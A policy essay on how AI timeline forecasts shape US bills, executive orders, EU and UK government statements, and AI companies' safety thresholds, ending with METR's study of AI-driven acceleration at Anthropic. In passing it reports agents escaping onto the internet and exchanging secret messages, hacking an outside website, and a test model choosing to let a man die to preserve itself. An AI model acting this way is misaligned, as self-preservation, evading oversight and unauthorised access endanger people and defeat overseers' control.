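### Bills to pace AI or ban superintelligence

Two months after Kokotajlo's testimony, House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act, which included a power much like the one he had asked for. They had published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. Targeted News Service dates the draft, a text for comment that they had not yet introduced, to 2 December.

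Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The part closest to Kokotajlo's proposal concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require a stated level of human oversight. They noted that these powers together would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

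A bound on inputs could be a 10% cap on research compute, and a bound on capabilities might limit how fast a company's models improve on an agreed set of tests. The clause that Hashim and colleagues quote gives no number for either, so CAISI would have to work out how tight a limit should be. Takeoff models are among the few tools for estimating how much a given cut in compute would slow research. Forecasts could therefore matter after the bill passed, when officials choose the numbers, even if nobody used one to draft it.

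Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

| | SAFE AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| First announced | 19 November 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | An independent and a Democrat |
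| Limits on development | Bounds on capabilities or inputs, where CAISI requires them | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI |
| Who would oversee it | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | A new Cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers |
| Penalties | Civil penalties | Up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" |
| Main reasons sponsors gave | Recent incidents and warnings from experts | Recent incidents and the companies' own pledges |
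| Dated forecast in the announcement | None | None |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act gave their reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer pointed to recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy argued that companies should show they had done the necessary work before releasing a system widely. The experts Beyer mentioned may well include forecasters, but he named none.

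Sanders and Casar relied even more on events. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It then lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also links the announcement to the Hugging Face attack.

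More incidents came out that week. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board, and that the company's executives had kept this quiet for weeks. Sen. Bernie Sanders had given somewhat different reasons for an earlier bill to halt the building of AI data centres. His office cited the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, along with remarks by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei that they would slow down under some conditions. None of these expert warnings is an estimate of when anything will happen.

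Sanders had planned Cotra's briefing for 16 September, 13 days after he and Casar announced the ban, the pause and the new agency. The briefing therefore cannot have given them those ideas and could at most have changed the details.

Even a legislator who trusted the forecasts would have trouble applying them to this bill, because its sponsors and Kokotajlo define superintelligence differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Kokotajlo told the Senate that superintelligence meant AI better than the best humans at everything, a much stricter definition. On a broad reading, the first part of the sponsors' definition could cover models that companies already sell,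 in which case superintelligence in the bill's sense has already arrived.

The timing in the SAFE AI Act suggests that its drafters did not rely on the short forecasts. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues considered its biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, which would be remarkably fast, those measures would begin in July 2028. That is less than six months before the date by which Kokotajlo gave automated research a 50% chance, and later than the date he and his colleagues moved to in November. Drafters who had planned around his forecast would probably have chosen a shorter delay or explained why they could not.

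Two other bills have a similar structure but would give less direct control over the pace of development. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Earlier in 2026, Trahan had joined the Republican Jay Obernolte on another AI safety bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, she wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her. Her own account is good evidence of why she backed the bill, though she may have left out reasons that were less convenient to give.

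Incidents and demonstrated abilities therefore explain the timing of these bills better than forecasts do, but they explain the pacing clause less well. No incident so far has involved AI taking over a company's research, so a power to limit that process addresses a danger that people have only predicted. Forecasters had described this danger for years, but so had the companies, which say openly that they want to automate research. Kokotajlo told the Senate that Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". The House members could have taken the idea from any of these sources. Neither bill's sponsors have given a reason showing that they relied on a forecast.

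### How a hearing tests evidence

A congressional hearing puts some pressure on a witness. The committee's majority chooses most of the witnesses, but House rules entitle the minority to call its own. Witnesses usually submit a written statement, speak for about five minutes and then take questions from members in turn. Forecasters can be prosecuted for lying to Congress but not for sincerely giving a bad estimate.

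Legislators can press a witness for a plain answer when the first one is evasive. At the House hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Clark whether an AI in one of Anthropic's experiments had chosen to let a man die to save itself. Clark answered that the company put its models into extreme situations, where they sometimes took actions that the company then had to study. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes", and Clark replied, "Correct."

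This worked because Krishnamoorthi already knew about the experiment. Testing a forecast takes more preparation, and few senators or their staff would know what to ask. A member could have asked Clark what probability he gave to early 2027, what evidence would make him move the date, and whether his definition of powerful AI matched anyone else's. A useful question for Kokotajlo would have been how far his date moves if AI speeds up programmers less than he thinks.

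Legislators also have little time. The House hearing lasted 100 minutes and 14 members asked questions, many about other reasonable concerns such as chip exports, electricity and jobs. Mahnken opened by saying that nobody could really predict how the AI competition would develop, and Clark followed with a date 18 months away. No member asked either of them to respond to the other. An assessment panel would have had to reconcile the two views and compare Clark's date with much later ones, such as the 2047 median from the survey of AI researchers.

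Because hearing time is short, members can send witnesses written questions for the record afterward, and the answers go into the printed record. The chairman, John Moolenaar, gave his colleagues a week to send theirs. Representative Jill Tokuda, who had run out of time, used one to ask whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI, and what that would mean for everyone else. A written answer can be longer and more careful than a spoken one, but the witnesses answer separately, and nobody has to check their answers against each other or against the research. Witnesses also answer only what members think to ask, whereas IPCC authors have to answer every reviewer's comment on their first two drafts.

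The larger difference is that a hearing does not have to reach a conclusion. The House committee's hearing ended with several incompatible statements about AI timing on the record, and later readers can quote whichever one suits them.

Parliamentary inquiries in the United Kingdom come closer to an assessment, because a committee hears evidence over months and then publishes findings that the government is expected to answer. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did this for large language models in February 2024, after hearing 41 witnesses. It concluded that existential risks from AI were almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to appear within a decade. The peers weighed the evidence together and stated how sure they were, but they were legislators judging a technical question. No rule requires the committee to revisit the question when the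 three years end in February 2027.

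## Timeline claims by presidents, ministers and their advisers

Heads of government and ministers can repeat a forecast in a speech the day they hear it, whereas a legislator has to persuade colleagues before a forecast can change the law. Outsiders rarely learn where the speaker got the forecast. The best-documented exception involves the European Commission, because a civil liberties group asked it for its sources.

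### "Already next year"

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for the EU's next seven-year budget to be more flexible. The EU had allocated 90% of its current budget from the start and kept less than 4% for changing needs, she said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (von der Leyen, 2025). Her first example of such a change was AI. When governments negotiated the current budget in 2019 and 2020, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

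She gave no source for either date. Cotra's 2020 median was also 2050, but surveys of AI researchers had for years produced dates around mid-century, so the match doesn't show that anyone in Brussels had read Cotra's report.

The forecast played a small part in the speech. Von der Leyen used it to argue that nobody can foresee what a seven-year budget will have to pay for, and then moved on to storms, floods and heatwaves. Her case for a flexible budget would have been just as strong if she had given no date and said only that expectations about AI had changed a great deal since 2020. It was also slightly odd to support it with a confident prediction, since she said in the next sentence that it was "simply impossible" to determine where innovation would lead.

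### What the Commission had relied on

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) requested the documents behind the claim. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission took about three months to answer. It cited the professional knowledge of its departments and a review of the scientific literature, and named four experts. One was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The others run companies that profit from AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

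The three executives had made different predictions. Amodei had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Huang had said in March 2024 that within five years AI could pass any test people take. Altman had written in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but gave no date. Only Amodei's date fits "next year", and he offered it as a possibility. In the speech it became something the Commission expected. A month later, Jack Clark, also of Anthropic, similarly moved from "could" to "will" before a House committee.

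The ICCL also noticed that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in the Commission's reply, and it complained to the European Ombudsman, as RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reported. A spokesperson answered that Commission staff use AI, always with human oversight. The link weakens the disclosure as evidence, because someone may have used a chatbot to look for supporting statements after the request arrived. If so, the four names show how the Commission justified the sentence afterwards, and perhaps not what the speechwriter had read in May.

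### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America. A week later there were more than 200, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Kris Shrishak, who works for the ICCL, had signed the letter.

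The signatories objected mainly to the sources. The part of the letter reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) calls the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", unsupported by empirical evidence or formal proof. The signatories thought the Commission damaged its reputation for reliable science and helped inflate a speculative bubble by repeating such claims. They also worried about its staff, who have to judge what AI companies say about their products while regulating those companies and buying from them. Besides a retraction, they wanted the Commission to examine other marketing claims carefully and, according to CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, to have access to independent scientific advice.

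The letter names Amodei, Huang and Altman but leaves out Bengio, who is harder to describe as having a commercial motive. He was also not a good source for a single date, because the first edition of his panel's report, published four months before the speech, described experts as divided over whether progress would be slow or extremely fast.

The Commission answered that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, its spokesperson said, "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested." The spokesperson added that planning had to stay flexible and prepare for different scenarios instead of relying on forecasts made five or ten years earlier. This is a fair summary of von der Leyen's wider argument, but it is not what she said about AI. Few people listening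 to a budget speech would have distinguished "approaching human reasoning" from "human-level AI". The spokesperson in effect replaced her claim with a weaker, more defensible one without withdrawing the original.

### Whether the source was good enough

These sources were inadequate for a statement by the Commission's president. Three of the four people named lead companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress. None of them had given a probability for 2026 that she could have cited. The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, or its group of chief scientific advisers could have written her a page on what experts expected and how much they disagreed.

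The scientists overstated their case, though. A financial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not make the forecast wrong. The heads of AI companies also see models that the public does not. Some people with no AI product to sell expected much the same, including Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who had published *AI 2027* seven weeks before the speech. Nobody can formally prove a forecast. According to CADE Project, the signatories also said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. METR's time-horizon trend, published two months before the speech, was evidence of very fast progress, although it gives no date for human-level reasoning.

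In her September 2023 State of the Union speech, von der Leyen had called for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, similar to the IPCC, according to ANSA's *Von der Leyen calls for global panel on challenges of AI*. VOV World's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI* reported that the panel would assess AI's risks and benefits for humanity so that countries could respond quickly and together. Twenty months later, her office used the kind of evidence that such a panel was meant to replace. The signatories might have disliked her panel too, since it would have included AI companies, but experts from outside those companies could at least have disagreed with them.

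A budget speech has little direct effect, but similar language appears in official plans. Shrishak and Birhane note that the Commission, in its *AI Continent* plan of April 2025, expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission also promised support for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, in the same plan, so its forecast was closer to a spending decision than the one in the budget speech. Shrishak and Birhane also criticized Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, for declaring in a speech that machines now surpass people in intelligence. He offered no evidence and praised Huang in the same speech.

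### How the claim looks at the end of 2026

"Next year" was 2026, and in mathematics AI has gone well beyond approaching human reasoning. In November 2026 mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI, after more than 160 years of failed attempts. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that one of its models had found, with no human input, the core of a surprisingly fast method for a famous logic problem.

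In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models ordinary research tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

Von der Leyen's wording was vague enough to cover both results. An AI that proves theorems nobody else could prove, but writes a worse research report than a competent employee, probably counts as "approaching" human reasoning. Her date was certainly far more accurate than 2050. The signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate", and the charge that it was unscientific has held up better.

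However, a good outcome does not make the method reliable. If AI had stalled in 2025, the Commission would have been relying on the same four people, with no way of knowing sooner that they were wrong. An adviser could have suggested that von der Leyen say that some experts think AI may reason about as well as people in certain fields by 2026, while others expect this to take decades. That statement was sound in May 2025, still looks sound now, and would have supported a flexible budget at least as well.

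### Vance and *AI 2027*

In the same week as von der Leyen's speech, *The New York Times* published the columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Vice President JD Vance. Douthat had recently had Kokotajlo on his podcast. Vance said he had not listened to that episode but had read the guest's paper, meaning *AI 2027*, and his own statement is better evidence of this than a news report.

Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know. He feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He also said that governments were not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and that he hoped Pope Leo would.

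People who favoured a pause disagreed about how to interpret this. Optimists pointed out that Washington treats almost every new technology as a contest with China, so a vice president who did not immediately reject a pause had presumably understood some of the danger of losing control. Pessimists thought that a politician who has to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China, and that *AI 2027* had encouraged people to see the choice that way.

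Readers can find arguments here for both racing and slowing down, and the lesson they take depends on which part strikes them most. The scenario's fictional China steals an American model and stays only months behind, which gives the fictional president a reason to hurry. In one of the two endings, the United States keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other, the leading company slows down and people survive.

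Other remarks in the interview suggest that Vance had not adopted the forecast. He expected AI mainly to make workers more productive, as he thought earlier technologies had, and gave the example of bank tellers after cash machines arrived. Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted that within a few years AI would be able to do nearly all such work. Vance may have found their story about losing control plausible but their timing much less so.

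The evidence shows that Vance mentioned *AI 2027*, but not that it changed his views. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He sounded more worried in May, but that may be because Douthat asked him directly about losing control, whereas in Paris he had chosen his own subject. In September 2026 he still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

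The scenario did have other readers in the White House. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI there, later complained about it in public.

Vance doubted a pause because China might not join in. Evidence about whether American inspectors could check that Chinese developers had stopped might have changed his mind, but a more precise date for AGI would not have addressed his doubt.

### Mythos and the June 2026 order

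The administration had started by assuming that the government's main job was to get out of the companies' way, the opposite of what the forecasters assumed. Three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed his own (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025), described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". Vice President Vance had known about *AI 2027* for at least half a year by then.

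The tone changed in spring 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column by Casey Newton, attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had let about 50 companies try the model, which was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed the company's plan to extend access to about 120 companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, and officials began discussing a formal review before release, an idea they had mocked when Biden's administration proposed it. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the sequence of events fits his account.

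Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites no forecast and gives no estimate of when AI will reach any level of ability. Nearly all of it concerns hacking. Trump told agencies to strengthen the defences of government computers within 30 days, created a clearing house where companies and officials would coordinate repairs to software flaws, and made it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI under this order as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

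The order also creates a category called "covered frontier models", defined by hacking ability rather than training compute. Officials are to develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify. A capable model can therefore qualify even if it was trained with too little compute to meet a compute threshold. But officials can only test a model that exists, and only if its developer cooperates. Under the voluntary scheme, companies can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Trump explicitly ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

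An order based on *AI 2027* or Davidson's model would have addressed AI taking over AI research, and might have required companies to report how much of that work AI already does. The June order does not address this. It does not name Mythos either, so the evidence that Mythos prompted it comes from the timing, press coverage and the order's narrow subject. Forecasts may still have helped some officials recognize the significance of Mythos sooner, but no official has left a record of that.

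The change of view was also smaller than Newton's headline suggests. In the order, Trump still celebrated "global AI dominance" and refused to burden companies with regulation. Officials objected to licensing in general but were willing to stop particular models. Within about two weeks of the order, US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI* reported.

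The Commission also reacted to Mythos. Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic* reports that Commission representatives met Anthropic for a briefing on the model's hacking abilities and were assessing what it meant for EU policy by early May. On 17 June, with Amodei present, von der Leyen told the G7 leaders that Europeans needed safe access to the best models. She was speaking about a model her officials could ask questions about, so she had a better basis for her remarks than in the budget speech.

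### "Super Intelligence"

Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to prepare for the possibility of slowing AI down and to help build the tools needed to do so.

On 29 September Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to a White House lunch about the risks of AI. A few hours later he signed another executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) explains that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, although existing laws keep the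 old wording. Technology companies signed a separate accord the same day, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The new name doesn't indicate what AI can do, because it also applies to the software that sorts an agency's mail. But it makes forecasts more confusing. Kokotajlo and the sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence already used the word to mean different things. Now an official who reads that "SI" may arrive within two years also has to work out whether the writer means a future machine or a chatbot already in use.

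Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The definition could help or make matters worse. If it covers all of today's AI, a law that bans or restricts "superintelligence" will need another word for its target.

On 4 October, a few days after the order, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its members include Vance, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible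 for.

To do that properly, they would have to take some view of how fast AI will improve, so this could become the first time senior US officials weigh timeline forecasts together. However, the members Ruberry lists are officials and political advisers, whereas scientists write IPCC reports. The members may ask outside experts for evidence, but that would not give those experts a say in the conclusions. Four months would be enough to compare the main forecasts and explain why they differ, if someone on the staff were given that job.

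### Britain's scenarios for 2030

The British government had done its own foresight work three years earlier. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023, shortly before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its staff consulted experts and reviewed evidence on trends in computing, data and algorithms. They wrote five scenarios, all set in 2030, and varied how capable AI had become by then. They did not build a timeline model or adopt anyone else's date for AGI.

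| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Highly capable open-source models that act with a lot of autonomy | Serious harm from misuse and accidents |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but narrow systems that technology companies control | Job losses and a public backlash |
| AI "wild west" | Many moderately capable systems, some run by authoritarian states | More malicious use than the authorities can handle |
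| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Very general systems, one of them perhaps too general to evaluate fully | Society depends on AI that nobody can be sure is safe |
| AI disappoints | Modest improvements on the models of 2023 | Little benefit and disillusioned investors |

The scenarios combined five uncertainties: how capable AI is, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. A minister given a forecast of AGI would learn only about the first, but the same very capable model is a different problem if anyone can download it than if one company keeps it on its own computers.

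The paper said that its scenarios were not predictions and gave none of them a probability. It reported that many experts considered an existential threat from AI very unlikely, but said there was not enough evidence to rule one out. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak kept that balance when he presented the government's analysis in a speech on 26 October 2023. He warned that people could in the worst case lose control of AI, but added that they did not need to lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen. Sunak's claim was less memorable than von der Leyen's, but the paper behind it was publicly available on the day he spoke.

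The IPCC does not assign probabilities to its emissions scenarios either, but it has a better reason. Future emissions depend largely on what governments decide, so assigning probabilities would partly mean predicting what its own readers will do. AI capabilities in 2030 also depend on decisions, but much depends on whether present methods keep working, which experts can estimate. Those estimates could have been expressed using the fixed scale of probability words, similar to the IPCC's, that Britain's intelligence analysts already have.

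Because the scenarios had no probabilities attached, ministers could prepare a little for everything or pick the scenario that suited their existing plans. In 2023, the scenario in which AI disappoints had the same standing as the other four, but it is now very hard to reconcile with the 2026 results in mathematics and hacking. If officials had put rough odds on each scenario, they could have revised them as those results came in and told ministers which preparations had become urgent.

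## Timeline models in AI companies' plans

AI companies have to prepare safeguards for models that do not exist yet, so their plans contain dates, growth rates and assumptions about how quickly AI will improve, most of which they supply themselves. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for a national AI plan, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It cited the October 2024 essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered such a date only as a possibility. Anthropic used the date to argue for government testing of models, tighter security and much more electricity. Three months later, Jack Clark repeated much the same date to the House committee.

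### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 version) promises particular safeguards once the company's models reach particular abilities. It has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company must then protect the model from thieves who lack a government's resources, and explain in writing how it has dealt with the risk that the model pursues goals of its own. The higher threshold, a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", requires security that could keep even a foreign government from stealing the model.

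An appendix puts a number on "dramatic". A model meets the threshold if effective compute, training compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows as much in one year as it did in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the past growth at about 35-fold a year:

growth at the threshold = 35 × 35 = 1,225, or roughly 1,000-fold in a year

Effective compute would then double about every five weeks instead of every ten. The threshold also applied if Anthropic merely projected such growth, so the company had to make its own forecast.

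Anthropic described the figure of 35-fold annual growth in effective compute as its own rough estimate. Epoch AI's public figures from around that time imply a lower rate of 12- to 15-fold, with the training compute of leading models growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient. Squaring the lower rate puts the threshold at 144- to 225-fold growth in a year, instead of roughly 1,000-fold. A company whose effective compute grew 300-fold in a year would pass the threshold based on Epoch AI's figures but fall well short of Anthropic's.

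The figure is also hard to reconcile with Davidson's takeoff model. He expected effective compute to grow 10,000-fold in about three years, or about 22-fold a year, while AI went from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. At Anthropic's historical rate, the same growth would take only 2.6 years, so the takeoff Davidson considered very quick would be slightly slower than the growth Anthropic treats as normal. He and Anthropic probably counted efficiency gains differently. Such differences make effective compute a poor unit for a safety threshold unless the company also publishes its method of measurement.

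The number does not appear to come from an outside forecast. Anthropic did credit "input from expert forecasters", among other sources, for its choice of which abilities to watch, but did not name the forecasters.

The lower threshold was the first to become hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The new version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of AI progress.

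The current version took effect in July 2026. Cotra (2026) summarizes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup must plausibly be due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing. The fastest sustained rate is a higher baseline than a six-year average, and applying it requires deciding when AI began to contribute "much".

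The April clarification makes the threshold much harder to reach than it may sound. Suppose that computing and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour:

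speed-up of labour = (speed-up of algorithms)² = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9

She then raised the figure to about ten, very tentatively, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

### Google DeepMind's three assumptions

Google DeepMind states its assumptions about the future more openly than the other companies. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues planned for AI systems at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They were highly uncertain about when such systems would arrive, but wrote, "we find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030".

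Because there may be little time, they preferred safeguards that engineers can quickly add to existing ways of training AI. A team that was sure it had 30 years could have put more into slow theoretical work. The plan clearly depends on a claim about timing, but the claim is weak. "Plausible" gives no probability, and even a 10% chance by 2030 would probably justify the same choice.

They also assumed that progress is roughly continuous, meaning that gradual increases in computing and research effort do not produce sudden large jumps in general ability. Under this assumption, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of models and leave the problems of far more capable ones for later.

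Finally, Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that AI could speed up its own development, in a loop like Davidson's. This makes continuity much less reassuring, because research effort can grow very fast if AI does the research. At five times the pace, a step that used to take a year might take ten weeks. They recognized that people would then have little time to notice problems, and suggested that AI may have to do part of the safety work.

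### OpenAI's category and its dates

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) treats AI self-improvement as one of three dangers to track, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024, and "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of a Critical model would be several months in which a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out safeguards for the Critical level.

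Anthropic therefore acts when the pace of progress doubles, while this OpenAI test requires progress five times as fast. The two multiples are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic measures overall ability and OpenAI measures the time between models. But a regulator who relied on the companies' policies would get very different warnings from them.

In October 2025 Sam Altman also announced dates for OpenAI's internal goals, an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company "may totally fail" to meet them. March 2028 is nine months before the date by which Kokotajlo told the Senate there was a 50% chance of automated AI research. A company sets a goal partly to make it come true and, unlike a forecaster, need not think it likely. An official could reasonably take OpenAI's goals as a sign of what it is trying to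 do, but they are little evidence of how likely it is to succeed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Cotra, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. The same week, METR, the nonprofit that produces the time-horizon measurements, published the most thorough outside study so far of whether that was true.

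Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

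Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees could start using them, which matters because a model can speed up research inside the company long before customers see it.

| Calculation | Pace relative to the earlier period |
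|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method matters more, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The figure is lower with all developers included partly because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. The overall judgement therefore depends heavily on other evidence that the team saw, and the team was not unanimous.

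Outsiders had already suggested several causes for Anthropic's progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered that the company might only be catching up, or might have made one unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation, which fits Kaplan's later disclosure about how little compute most of the year's Claude models had used. It judged that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Applied to the central estimate:

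speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top, so the answer could be anything from a modest increase to more than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about the share. One told METR that AI let people try experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

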